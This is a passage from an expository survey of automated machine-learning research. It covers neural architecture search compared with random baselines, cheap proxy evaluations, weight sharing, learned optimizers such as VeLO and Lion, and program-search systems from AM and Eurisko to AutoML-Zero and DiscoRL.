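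Yang and colleagues widened the comparison to eight methods and five image datasets, including sports scenes and flowers. In 13 of the 40 pairings, the searched designs did worse on average than random ones from the same search space. Only one method, PDARTS, beat random designs on all five datasets, by 0.2 to 1.2 percent. Since most of the methods had been tuned on CIFAR-10, the poorer results elsewhere may partly reflect settings that did not carry over. Even so, needing to retune for each dataset would be a shortcoming in a technology meant to spare people the tuning.

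Search algorithms can still outperform random sampling. Zoph and colleagues found that their controller beat random search by more than a point in short training runs, though the margin was smaller than in the original work. When Yu and colleagues gave ENAS and NAO the true NASBench-101 scores in place of estimates from shared weights, the algorithms' chances of beating random draws rose to 90 and 92 percent. They had done worse before because the estimates were inaccurate. The June 2026 review *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* still describes random search as often matching or beating structured methods on a fixed budget, although the reason it gives is mainly an argument against grid search.

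How much a search method can gain also depends on the search space. Accuracy varies widely in NASBench-101, with a standard deviation of nearly 6 points, and even 2,000 random draws leave half a point to gain. In the DARTS space, Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random designs. The worst scored 96.18 percent and the best 97.56 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. Retraining the same design with a different random seed changed its score by 0.13 points on average. A search method in that space can therefore improve accuracy very little, and much of the apparent improvement is noise.

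### A billion billion similar designs

The DARTS space looks enormous on paper. A cell has two inputs and four internal points. Each point takes two of the earlier points as its inputs and applies one of seven operations to each. The first internal point has one possible pair of inputs, the second has three, the third six and the fourth ten. The number of possible cells is

$$(1 \times 3 \times 6 \times 10) \times (7^2)^4 \approx 10^9$$

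A network needs a normal cell and a reduction cell, so there are about 10¹⁸ networks.

*On Redundancy and Diversity in Cell-based Neural Architecture Search* (Wan, Ru and colleagues, 2022) examined why so many designs perform so similarly. The team took roughly 2,600 of the best designs from a public collection of more than 50,000, which came from random sampling and over ten search methods. For every operation in every cell, they estimated how much accuracy would change if it were replaced with another or rewired. Most operations had little effect. When the team switched off operations in 30 of these designs, starting with the least important, accuracy didn't drop measurably until they had removed about six of the 16 operations in a design.

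Good designs used three of the seven operations almost exclusively, and replacing the reduction cell with a copy of the normal cell made no significant difference. With only those three operations and one cell, the same calculation gives 180 × 3⁸, or about 1.2 million designs, so twelve of the original eighteen orders of magnitude came from choices that barely affect the score.

The parts that did matter were familiar. Wan and colleagues found a ResNet-style skip connection in 98.5 percent of the top designs, compared with about half of random designs. It usually appeared together with separable convolutions, a type of filter that needs less computation and that human designers had already combined with skip connections. The team then generated random designs that had to include such skip connections and could use only separable convolutions elsewhere. Two of these designs had errors of 2.27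 and 2.29 percent on CIFAR-10, while nine designs from published searches, retrained in the same way, ranged from 2.27 to 2.92 percent.

Someone who knew ResNet and separable convolutions could have written those two rules without any search. But the rules came from an analysis of search results, so the searches did produce some knowledge about which known parts mattered. Nobody extracted that knowledge for several years, partly because papers competed on accuracy. Wan and colleagues estimate that almost 80 percent of papers proposing new search methods at three leading conferences in the preceding year reported major results in this search space or close relatives of it.

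Yang and colleagues tested whether any arrangement would work because the seven operations were so well chosen. They substituted a deliberately inferior set, including 11 × 11 filters, and average accuracy fell by only 0.18 points. They attribute this small drop to the cell structure, which people had also designed. Even a perfect search of the DARTS space would have gained little over a random draw, so most of any larger improvement had to come from outside that space.

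### Phones and other hardware

Architecture search did better where the goal was a good network for a particular chip. People find it hard to predict how fast a layout will run on a phone, because that depends on memory and on how well the chip handles each operation, but a system can simply measure it. *MnasNet* (2018), by Mingxing Tan, Bo Chen and colleagues at Google, built the measurement into the reward:

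$$\text{reward} = \text{accuracy} \times \left(\frac{\text{measured time}}{\text{target time}}\right)^{-0.07}$$

A network that takes twice the target time loses about 5 percent of its reward, so it has to be noticeably more accurate to be chosen. MobileNetV3, a 2019 Google network for phones, combined such a search with a second algorithm that trimmed the layers. Its designers then reworked the slow first and last layers by hand. The final network was faster than its hand-designed predecessor and about three percentage points more accurate on ImageNet.

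Random search can also serve as a baseline in this setting if the random designs run at about the target speed, since a slower network could otherwise win on accuracy alone. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020) therefore compared search only with random designs whose running time was within a millisecond of the target. Fully training 15 to 30 such designs took about as much compute as one run of the search method. The search method's advantage over random designs varied by problem but was substantial on some of the larger, realistic tasks.

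*EfficientNet* (2019), by Tan and Quoc Le, became one of the most widely used products of architecture search. The search designed only the smallest network in the family. Tan and Le produced the larger ones with a rule that increases the number of layers, the number of filters and the picture size together. One step of the rule multiplies these by 1.2, 1.1 and 1.15, and the amount of arithmetic grows by

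$$1.2 \times 1.1^2 \times 1.15^2 \approx 1.9$$

The largest network classified about 84 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly with roughly an eighth as many weights as the previous best network. The scaling rule also improved hand-designed networks, including ResNet, so part of the credit belongs to the people who devised the rule.

These are real successes if judged by adoption. In each, people supply the types of block and the scoring formula, and the system finds the arrangement that suits a given device. That search has to be repeated for every new chip, and few researchers would mind giving it up.

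### Searches for a better transformer

Language models were a harder test for architecture search. Since about 2018, nearly all of them have used the transformer, an architecture that researchers, mostly at Google, designed by hand in 2017. Its central operation, attention, lets the model draw on any earlier part of the text when it processes a word. Two Google projects tried to improve the transformer through evolutionary search, and both included the existing transformer in the starting population.

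David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le searched for a better translation model in *The Evolved Transformer* (2019). The winning design kept attention but added wide separable convolutions, parallel branches, and gates that let one part of a layer scale another part's output. It translated better than the original transformer at every size they tested, most clearly at the smallest, and matched the original's large version with over a third fewer weights. Google used the design in 2020 in Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion weights, but it did not become the standard layout. In 2021, Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google retested many proposed changes to the transformer under new conditions, and most, including the Evolved Transformer, brought no clear improvement.

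*Primer* (2021), by So and five colleagues, started from more basic mathematical operations and aimed directly at language modelling. Most of its gain came from two small changes. One squares the output of ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The other adds a short convolution after the steps that prepare attention's inputs, so that each position mixes with its immediate neighbours. The team reported that, at 1.9 billion weights, Primer matched the ordinary transformer's performance with a third of the training compute.

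Adoption has been partial at best, although a saving of that size should have attracted everyone who trained large models. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 models of 2024 used the squared ReLU. Most other openly documented model families, including Meta's Llama, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, use SwiGLU, which the Google researcher Noam Shazeer put together by hand in 2020. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their model designs, so outsiders cannot tell whether those models use anything from Primer.

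SwiGLU itself uses Swish, a smooth alternative to ReLU that Prajit Ramachandran, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le found by automatic search in 2017. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had written down the same function a year earlier, without a search. Small pieces like Swish and the squared ReLU have spread further in language models than any complete architecture found by search. They take only a line or two of code, so a team can test one on its own model without adopting the rest of the design.

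## The cost of testing a candidate, and the errors of cheap tests

If a search tests n candidates and each test costs c, the total cost is

$$C = n \times c$$

Google could afford the 22,400 GPU-days that Zoph and Le's 12,800 image classifiers took, about 1.75 GPU-days each. A large language model takes far more. Meta reported that the largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train, or about eleven weeks on the roughly 16,000 chips it used. Testing 12,800 such models one after another would take about 2,700 years, and even sixty random draws would take almost thirteen years.

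A better search algorithm can only reduce n, the number of candidates tested, so researchers also reduce c, the compute each test takes, by using proxy evaluations. Nearly all of them do this. In the list of architecture searches that Dong and colleagues compiled, only one, from 2009, uses no shortcut.

### The energy bill of one search

A public dispute about energy use shows how much a proxy can save. In 2019 Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum estimated that the search that produced the Evolved Transformer emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes, fuel included. Press reports often presented this figure as the emissions from training a single AI model.

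David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, recalculated the figure in 2021 from the company's own records and got 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less. Strubell's team had assumed that the search trained full-size translation models, but it had trained much smaller ones as proxies. That assumption alone made the estimate 18.7 times too high. The remaining factor of nearly five came from Google's more efficient chips and data centres.

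Patterson's team also pointed out that a search runs once, but many models can use its result. By their estimate, using the Evolved Transformer in the chatbot Meena saved about 15 times the emissions of the search. Three of the nine authors had built the search. Outsiders could not have made the same calculation, because the original paper had not reported the search's energy use.

### Measuring whether a cheap test ranks correctly

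A proxy does not need to give accurate scores. If it marked every candidate down by ten points, the search would still pick the same winner, so what matters is the order. The usual measure is Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that compares the candidates two at a time. If the two tests agree on the order of P pairs and disagree on Q, then for N candidates without ties

$$\tau = \frac{P - Q}{N(N-1)/2}$$

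A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means that one ranking reverses the other. Take five invented image classifiers:

| Candidate | Accuracy after full training | Accuracy after short training |
|---|---|---|
| A | 94.6 | 88.9 |
| B | 94.3 | 90.2 |
| C | 93.8 | 87.5 |
| D | 93.1 | 84.0 |
| E | 92.7 | 86.3 |

Five candidates make ten pairs. The short test reverses two of them, A and B, and D and E, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. In general, the test orders a share (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs correctly, which here is 80 percent, but it still picks the wrong winner. If it had reversed B and C instead of A and B, τ would again be 0.6, but the search would have found the best candidate. τ weights all pairs equally, although the success of a search depends mostly on the top of the ranking being right.

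*Efficient Evaluation Methods for Neural Architecture Search* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) collects values of tau for many cheap tests. Its results cover NAS-Bench-101 and NAS-Bench-201, a similar set of 15,625 small image classifiers that researchers have also trained in advance. The last row of the table comes from *CoRA-NAS* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

| Cheap test | Tau, NAS-Bench-101 | Tau, NAS-Bench-201 |
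|---|---|---|
| Half of the usual training | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| A quarter of the usual training | – | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10 in place of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes | – | 0.87 |
| Weight sharing | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Best predictor fitted to fully trained networks | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Synflow, a score for untrained networks | −0.06 | 0.57 |
| Size of the gradients in an untrained network | −0.28 | 0.40 |
| Number of weights | – | 0.58 |

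The numbers come from different papers, so gaps of a few hundredths mean little.

### Shorter training and smaller data

Stopping training early can misrank networks because they learn at different speeds. Suppose network A's percent accuracy after t passes over the data is 95 − 30t^(−0.5) and network B's is 92 − 30t^(−0.8). After ten passes, B has 87.2 percent accuracy and A has 85.5, but after a hundred, A is ahead with 92.0 percent to B's 91.2.

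Learning-curve prediction is meant to correct for this. It fits a formula such as a − bt^(−c) to the first few passes and ranks networks by the final performance it predicts. This works if the rest of training follows the same curve, but many training recipes lower the learning rate towards the end, which produces a late jump in performance that the early points do not show. Another approach trains a model to recognise which early curves end well, but that model needs examples of trained networks. Song and colleagues describe one such project, which built its predictors from collections of 300 to 1,000 networks.

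The common safeguard is to use the short test only for a first selection. Zoph and colleagues trained each of their NASNet candidates for 20 passes through the data, then fully retrained the best 250 to find the winner. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) describes a system that still works this way. It ranks up to 160 designs using shortened training, then fully retrains the top eight.

Training on less data can preserve the ranking better. Researchers sample the pictures, shrink them, or use a smaller dataset, as in the NASNet search. A sample may leave out rare classes, and shrinking removes detail that a good network could have used. Song and colleagues report a tau of 0.83 for CIFAR-10 as a stand-in for ImageNet, but the ImageNet pictures in that benchmark are only 16 by 16 pixels, smaller than those in CIFAR-10. The result is therefore weak evidence for how well CIFAR-10 predicts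 rankings on full-size photographs.

Shrinking the network preserves the ranking of designs only if they all lose about the same accuracy. Song and colleagues explain that this often fails because removing a layer may do no harm in a large network, where the layer was redundant, but can severely reduce the accuracy of a small one.

Combining tests that need little compute helps. Yang and colleagues ranked all of NAS-Bench-201 with five scores that need no training, then trained 1,000 of the designs for 30 of the usual 200 passes and used those early curves to correct the ranking. On CIFAR-100, the designs this method selected averaged 73.32 percent accuracy, against 73.37 for the best in the collection. The training used as much compute as 150 full runs. With those 150 runs, random search could on average find a design in the top 0.7 percent of this small space.

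### Weight sharing

*Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) criticized earlier searches for training each network to the end, measuring its accuracy and then discarding its weights. Its method, ENAS, builds one large network, later called a supernet, that contains every candidate as a subset of its connections. At each training step, the system picks a candidate, switches on its part of the supernet and adjusts only those weights. To score a candidate later, it switches on that part again and measures accuracy on validation images, with no further training.

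The search took less than 16 hours on one GPU, under a thousandth of the GPU-hours of the earlier searches. The resulting network had an error rate of 2.89 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.65 percent for NASNet. The reduction in compute is smaller when a search tests few candidates. *Agentic neural architecture search for clinical prediction from electronic health records* (2026) reports that, for five evaluations, a supernet used a quarter of the compute of separate training, and that it ranked models for hospital records informatively.

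Thousands of different networks share each filter, so an update that suits one candidate can spoil the weights for another. A candidate's score therefore depends on which others the system trained most recently. *Fitting the Search Space of Weight-sharing NAS with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020) measured this effect by scoring 10,000 candidates, training the supernet for a few more steps and scoring them again. Tau between the two rankings was only 0.547, which means almost a quarter of all pairs of candidates had switched order.

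Some of the error is systematic. *How Does Supernet Help in Neural Architecture Search?* (2020) found that shared weights favour big networks. *Evaluating Efficient Performance Estimators of Neural Architectures* (Ning, Tang and colleagues, 2020) found the opposite bias early in training, when simple networks look better because they learn faster. More training reduced that bias. In the DARTS search space, the paper also found that ranking by loss worked better than ranking by accuracy. Even then, only 31 percent of the designs that the supernet placed in the top 5 percent belonged there, compared with 5 percent for random picks, so the ranking was useful but far from reliable.

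In *To Share or Not To Share*, Pourchot, Ducarouge and Sigaud (2020) tested whether such a ranking beats random search when the supernet's training time is counted. They used seven search spaces, the full NAS-Bench-101 and six subsets of it. Retraining the ten top-ranked designs beat random search on five spaces, with no clear difference on the other two. On the full NAS-Bench-101, the gain was about a quarter of a percentage point. When they used only the top-ranked design, weight sharing did worse than random search on two spaces.

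A higher rank correlation did not predict a better search. In the worst case, the correlation was higher than for the whole collection, but the supernet overrated designs with a 3 × 3 filter in one position, and those designs filled the top of its ranking. In another part of the collection, it overrated designs with skip connections, but this bias helped because those designs were better on average.

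### Scoring networks before training

Zero-cost proxies score a network without training it. They pass one small batch of data through the network with its random starting weights and compute a score in seconds or less. Some add up how strongly the loss depends on each weight, an idea from research on which weights can be removed from a network. Others check whether the network responds differently to different images, on the theory that a network that responds to them all in much the same way will learn poorly.

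An obvious baseline is to count the weights and prefer the bigger network. Ning and colleagues found that most zero-cost proxies ranked designs worse than this baseline did. Yang and colleagues' 2026 comparison shows some progress. On CIFAR-10, eight of the 17 published scores they tested had a higher tau than the number of weights, and the best reached 0.75. But when they used each score to choose a single network, only one of the 17 led to a more accurate network on average than taking the biggest.

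Bigger networks are usually more accurate, so a score that partly measures size will look informative. That part of the score doesn't help a researcher who has already fixed the size and wants the best design within it. Ning and colleagues also found that most of these scores gave similar rankings when random noise replaced the pictures, which means those scores have little to do with the task the network is supposed to learn.

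### The luck of the winner

Selection noise can be large even when the test itself is unbiased. Suppose 1,000 candidates are equally good and their scores differ only by luck, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner looks better than it is by

$$0.2 \times 3.24 \approx 0.65 \text{ points}$$

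With ten candidates the overstatement would be 0.31 points, and with 10,000 it would be 0.77.

In practice candidates do differ, so part of the winner's lead is real. If true quality has standard deviation s and the luck in the scores has standard deviation σ, both normal, the real part is on average

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + \sigma^2}$$

When the candidates' true scores and the test's errors both have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the top-scoring candidate of 1,000 appears 0.92 points above average but is really 0.46 points above. If a cheaper test doubles the standard deviation of the errors to 0.4 points, the top scorer appears 1.45 points above average but is really 0.29 points above. The noisier test makes the search look more successful, though it finds a worse candidate.

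Testing the winner again on new images gives an unbiased estimate of its quality. It cannot recover a better candidate that the search discarded earlier, so researchers retrain several finalists. Repeating a biased test doesn't help either. If a supernet scores one kind of filter too highly, searching more candidates only finds more designs with that filter.

### VeLO

The most expensive attempt to automate a piece of machine learning in this way concerned the optimizer, the rule that decides how to change a network's weights after each batch of data. People designed the usual ones, such as Adam. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, replaced the rule with a small neural network. If φ stands for the weights of the model in training and g for the gradients, which give the direction in which each weight raises the loss, then each step is

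$$\phi_{t+1} = \phi_t - U(g_t, \dots;\, \theta)$$

U is the learned optimizer and θ its own weights. The dots stand for other inputs, such as the current loss and the fraction of training completed. One part of U processes each layer of the model being trained as a whole and produces a tiny network that computes the change to each of that layer's weights. This tiny network has four units in each hidden layer.

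Finding θ is called meta-training, and a candidate is one setting of θ. To evaluate a candidate, the system has to train a whole model and measure its final loss. Metz and colleagues altered θ slightly at random, trained models with the altered versions, and moved θ in the direction that gave lower final losses. They did this across a wide variety of randomly generated tasks, including training image classifiers and small language models. Because some tasks took over a thousand times longer than others, the system chose quick ones more often. Meta-training ran for about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips and used roughly 4,000 TPU-months, or nearly three million chip-hours.

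On 83 test tasks, each small enough to finish within an hour on one chip, VeLO reportedly trained every model faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate. It was more than four times faster on about half of the tasks and more than sixteen times faster on 14 percent. It also needed no tuning, so in principle the searches its users skipped could save as much compute as meta-training had used.

In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) independently compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers, run on default settings, on four larger tasks from MLCommons, an industry benchmark group. The tasks were classifying ImageNet photographs, predicting clicks on advertisements, reconstructing medical scans and predicting properties of molecules. Adam reached the target training loss or accuracy within the time limit on all four tasks. VeLO reached it only on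 the molecule task, and took longer than Adam.

VeLO did better on validation data, which is usually what people care about. On the benchmark's speed score, where 1 means fastest on every task, it scored 0.71, and the best hand-designed optimizer scored 0.49. Rezk and colleagues suspect that VeLO benefited from fitting the training data less closely, since several of these models had begun to memorise it. Even if so, a user who wants good validation accuracy would still have been better off with VeLO on this measure.

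They also dispute the claim that VeLO needs no tuning, because it requires the planned number of training steps in advance. On the advertising task, VeLO reached the training target only when they entered 75 percent of the available steps, and on the molecule task only when they entered the full number. This is a fair correction to the original claim but a weaker argument for Adam, because the learning-rate schedule they used for Adam also needs the number of steps in advance.

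They attribute the disappointing training speed to the fact that VeLO's 83 test tasks resembled the ones it had learned from, while the MLCommons tasks did not. Success on small, quick tasks was an imperfect proxy for performance on the MLCommons tasks. VeLO did better in other tests. *PyLO* (2025) found it competitive with Adam, or better, on vision transformers of three sizes. Neither result comes close to the original speedups. The developers of large language models have mostly kept to AdamW, a variant of Adam, or moved to Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues designed by hand in 2024.

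Small tasks cannot be the whole explanation, because later learned optimizers were meta-trained on even smaller ones. *Celo2* (2026) reports beating VeLO on a language model with 1.3 billion weights after a few GPU-hours of meta-training. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) meta-trained on four simple image tasks with a one-layer network and outperformed a strong AdamW baseline on much larger models. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (October 2026) reports an optimizer that took 0.87 GPU-hours to meta-train. It then trained a model with about 10,000 times as many weights as any it had learned from, and roughly matched Adam on a small GPT-style language model. These results suggest that much of VeLO's computing was unnecessary, and that the form people choose for the update rule strongly affects whether results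 on small tasks carry over to larger models.

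## Program synthesis: searching for learning algorithms as code

Neural architecture search could only arrange parts people had chosen, and VeLO could only adjust the weights of an update rule whose form people had fixed. A programming language can express almost any learning algorithm, including ones nobody has thought of. If narrow search spaces were the main reason automated research fell short, searching over programs should do much better. Researchers have tried this since the 1970s, although the best-known early attempts were in mathematics.

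### AM and Eurisko

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, completed a program called AM in 1976. It started with simple concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, rules of thumb for creating concepts and rating how interesting they were. Each concept was a short piece of code in the programming language LISP, and AM made new concepts by altering and combining old ones.

One of AM's heuristics was to look at extreme cases. In one run, AM applied it to divisors by looking for numbers with very few. It found 24 examples with exactly two divisors and stored them as a new concept, which Lenat renamed "primes". Another heuristic was to restrict an operation to an interesting subset of its inputs. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) describes how AM restricted addition to primes, matched the sums with the even numbers, and so arrived at Goldbach's 1742 conjecture that every even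 number above two is the sum of two primes.

Then AM's progress slowed. Its heuristics suited sets and simple arithmetic, and they worked less well as its concepts moved further from them. Lenat expected to fix this easily by letting AM discover new heuristics the same way it discovered new concepts. In 1983, he reported in *EURISKO* that this nearly always produced useless rules, and sometimes harmful ones.

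Lenat's explanation was that LISP is closely related to mathematics, so a small change to the code for one useful concept often gave the code for another. For example, deleting one condition from a short LISP function that tests whether two lists are equal turns it into a test of whether they have the same length. Much of AM's apparent inventiveness therefore came from LISP. But small changes to heuristics written in LISP usually broke them. Lenat and Brown concluded in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984) that the choice of representation plays a crucial role in forming theories.

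LISP can express any algorithm, including any heuristic AM lacked, but AM could only reach programs a few small changes away from those it had. This complicates the idea that narrow search spaces were the problem.

Haase traced part of the stagnation to CANONIZE, the heuristic that took AM from sets to numbers. It replaced all lists of the same length with one standard list, and Lenat named these "Numbers". But CANONIZE recognised only a few kinds of relation between lists, and it could do nothing further with the standard lists it produced, so AM used it only once. Haase concluded that discovery stops unless a program can build further concepts from its new ones.

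For his next program, Eurisko, Lenat designed a language that split each heuristic into dozens of labelled parts, so that small changes usually produced meaningful heuristics. Eurisko became famous for winning a 1981 national tournament of the war game Traveller, in which players design fleets of spaceships under some 200 pages of rules. Most entrants brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons.

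Some of Eurisko's best ideas exploited flaws in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, so the first hit left 100 and did no harm. As Lenat acknowledged, Eurisko had found loopholes, and little of what it found would apply to real ships. A naval researcher would therefore have learned almost nothing from its winning tournament score.

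Lenat also took part in the search. Eurisko ran for 1,300 hours on this problem, and about every 12 hours he removed heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He credited 60% of the win to himself and 40% to the program. In mathematics, where human researchers had left fewer easy discoveries, Eurisko ran for about 500 hours and produced 200 interesting concepts and 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory.

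### AutoML-Zero

AutoML-Zero was a much purer test of program search because it started from empty programs and used no heuristics about what might be interesting. Real and colleagues chose its 65 operations from mathematics that students typically learn by the end of high school, such as adding vectors or taking a sine. They deliberately left out derivatives, so the search had to find programs that calculated which direction to adjust a weight.

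Every program has three parts. Setup runs once and fills the memory with starting values. Predict reads an example and writes a prediction to a fixed place in memory. Learn then receives the correct answer and can change anything in memory, including the numbers that serve as weights. After training, the system runs Predict alone on new examples and records the error.

The search used the same kind of evolution as the 2018 search for image-classifier cells, here with 100 to 1,000 programs. The parent is the best of ten random ones, a choice called tournament selection. The system then changes a copy of the parent in one of three ways:

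- inserting or removing an instruction
- replacing all the instructions in one of the three parts with random ones
- changing an input, an output address or a constant in one instruction

The system had to test each program with very little computation. The main tasks asked a program to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart. The system first compressed each picture from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. It also recognised programs that behaved identically and reused their scores, and it stopped weak ones early. One processor core could process 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second.

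Even so, good programs were very hard to find by chance. For the easiest problem, fitting data with a linear relationship, only about one random program in 10⁷ did better than a hand-written solution, although the researchers had restricted the search to the operations a solution needs and fixed the right number of instructions. For the hardest of four such problems, the figure was about one in 10¹², so a single core testing 10,000 programs a second would need about three years on average to find one. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on the easiest problem, and its lead grew with difficulty. Random search found nothing once the data were no longer linear.

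The researchers then generated data with small two-layer neural networks with random weights, and searched for a program that could learn from it. With data from a single network, the search copied that network's weights into the program. With data from many networks, copying no longer worked, and the search produced a two-layer network together with backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. So a search could rediscover a central idea of modern machine learning, though the researchers had again limited it to operations that small networks use.

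In 13 of 20 searches using all 65 operations and the CIFAR-10 tasks, the best program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs of classes the search had not used. After tuning on full-size pictures, the best program overall reached 84.1 percent accuracy, compared with 82.2 percent for the two-layer network. It added noise to its inputs, multiplied inputs together, kept every correction to the weights the same size, and made its predictions from the sum of its weights over the course of training. Researchers already knew all of these techniques or close variants of them.

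The search also adapted its programs to the training conditions. When the researchers allowed only ten passes over the data, all 30 runs produced programs that lower the learning rate during training, compared with only three of 30 when they allowed a hundred passes.

By 2020, hand-designed networks had long exceeded 96 percent on all ten classes at once, so 84 percent on two classes was far from the state of the art. AutoML-Zero's search space was broader than a menu of layers, but it left out important parts of modern practice. Its language could not express convolution, the basis of the hand-designed networks, or batch normalisation, which adjusts a layer's values using statistics from many examples at once. It also had no loops or function calls, so the search had to find each layer of a network separately.

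People also had to repair the programs it found. A program might use the square of some vector as its learning rate because that happened to give a suitable number on the search tasks. The researchers had to find such expressions and replace them with adjustable constants before the program would work on other tasks.

### Lion

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, adapted this approach to find an optimizer that people would use. They kept the network and its gradients fixed and searched only for the function that turns each gradient into a change in the weights. The programs could combine 45 mathematical functions and store two values per weight, as AdamW does.

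The best of more than two million random programs was clearly worse than AdamW, so the evolutionary search started with a population of 1,000 copies of AdamW. Before running a new program, the system worked out the types and shapes of its variables to reject invalid code, and checked whether it was equivalent to an earlier program. About 89 percent of programs were repeats by the end of a search, and skipping these repeats cut the computation roughly tenfold.

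Each test trained a small model for up to 20 minutes on one TPU chip. One search covered 200,000 to 300,000 programs but had to test only 20,000 to 30,000 of them. With repeats and restarts, the project used about 3,000 TPU-days.

The final training jobs were more than 10,000 times larger than these tests, and many programs got better on the tests while getting worse on larger models. In half of 50 searches, this began early in the run. The team therefore tested the best programs on progressively larger tasks. A program that beat the baseline on a task ten times larger moved on to one a hundred times larger, and so on.

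The winner still contained a lot of clutter. The researchers removed an arcsine, a hyperbolic cosine and a step that limited the gradient's size, none of which improved quality. They also saw that dividing a number by the square root of its own square just gives its sign. Another pair of lines updated a stored value v using the gradient g in a roundabout way, and with rounded constants these simplify to

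$$v_{\text{new}} = 1.1\,(0.9v + 0.1g) - 0.1g = 0.99v + 0.01g$$

The search's unrounded constants would give about 0.997v + 0.003g, so the rounding also tripled the influence of each new gradient. The result was Lion. If w is a weight, m its stored average of past gradients, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay, then each step is

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\,\big[\operatorname{sign}(0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,g_t) + \lambda w_{t-1}\big]$$

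$$m_t = 0.99\,m_{t-1} + 0.01\,g_t$$

Apart from weight decay, Lion moves every weight by exactly η, up or down. Suppose the stored average m is 0.02 and a new gradient of −0.3 arrives. Lion takes the sign of a weighted blend of the two, 0.018 − 0.03 = −0.012, so the weight moves up, although the average alone would have moved it down. The stored average falls only to 0.0168. Lion thus reacts quickly to a large new gradient while retaining information from older ones.

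Lion stores one value per weight while AdamW stores two, and in one case this halved the number of chips needed to train an image model. Lion is best seen as an improved member of a known family of methods. The closest earlier one, signSGD, also uses only the sign of each weight's update, but people designed it and it handles past gradients differently.

Chen and colleagues reported that Lion cut the compute for pretraining some image classifiers by up to a factor of five. Language results were weaker. Lion trained up to twice as fast as AdamW on small text collections, but for models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights trained on a much larger collection, it reached the same perplexity as Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam. The models trained with Lion scored slightly better on test questions. Judged by adoption, Lion is one of the better results of automated search. Google adopted it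 for predicting clicks on search advertisements, and MosaicML used it in 2023 to train its open language model MPT-7B.

Later comparisons have been less favourable. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tuned eleven optimizers separately for language models. In models with 0.1 to 0.5 billion weights, Lion needed at most about 5 percent more text than AdamW to reach the same loss, and sometimes slightly less, but its disadvantage grew with model size. Chen and colleagues found that Lion's steps usually run 2 to 15 percent faster, so the two may take about the same time in practice.

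Careful tuning explains much of the difference from earlier claims about new optimizers. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in a widely used AdamW recipe could double its speed, so a new method could appear twice as fast just because the baseline was badly tuned. Lion also needed a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW, and would have looked worse with AdamW's settings. The best optimizers in the comparison, such as Muon, were designed by hand and treat each layer's weights as a matrix instead of handling them one by one. Even their speedup over AdamW fell from 1.4 times for models with 0.1 billion weights to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion.

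### A discovered rule for reinforcement learning

The most impressive result in this line of work comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to earn rewards, such as points in a video game. It is not strictly program synthesis, because the discovered rule is a neural network, like VeLO, rather than readable code. But the aim was still to have a machine find the learning algorithm.

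Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *DiscoRL*, a project at Google DeepMind, let the search decide what an agent should predict as well as how it should learn. Human-designed rules often have the agent predict something specific, such as how much reward an action will bring. DiscoRL's agents also make extra predictions that have no assigned meaning at first. A second network, the meta-network, takes the agent's predictions and rewards and computes the loss that the agent then tries to reduce. If θ stands for the agent's weights and η now for the weights of the meta-network, the two levels of learning are in outline

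$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_\eta(\theta), \qquad \eta \leftarrow \eta + \beta\,\nabla_\eta J(\theta)$$

L is the loss that the meta-network defines, J measures how well the agents perform after learning from L, and α and β set the step sizes. At first the meta-network is random, so the agents learn nothing useful. The system then repeatedly adjusts the meta-network in the direction that would have made the agents perform better.

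This takes a lot of computation, since each adjustment requires tracing how the rule affected the learning of a large population of agents. DeepMind built software to handle hundreds of agents in parallel and saved memory by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them. This computation only has to be done once, however, and the team has released the rule for others to use.

The team tested the rule on environments they had not used to discover it. They discovered one version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and used it unchanged to train agents on two other collections, ProcGen and DMLab-30. For Disco103, they added those collections to the discovery process, then tested both versions on three further games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. DiscoRL beat or rivalled the best existing rules on several of these benchmarks. It also worked for agents with many more weights and much more training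 data than the agents used to discover it.

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) described a rule, learned in toy environments, that made some progress on Atari games. Five years later, a larger and more varied set of environments helped produce a rule that matched the best human designs. Oh and colleagues found that this newer rule kept improving as they added environments and experience, which suggests that it had not reached its limit.

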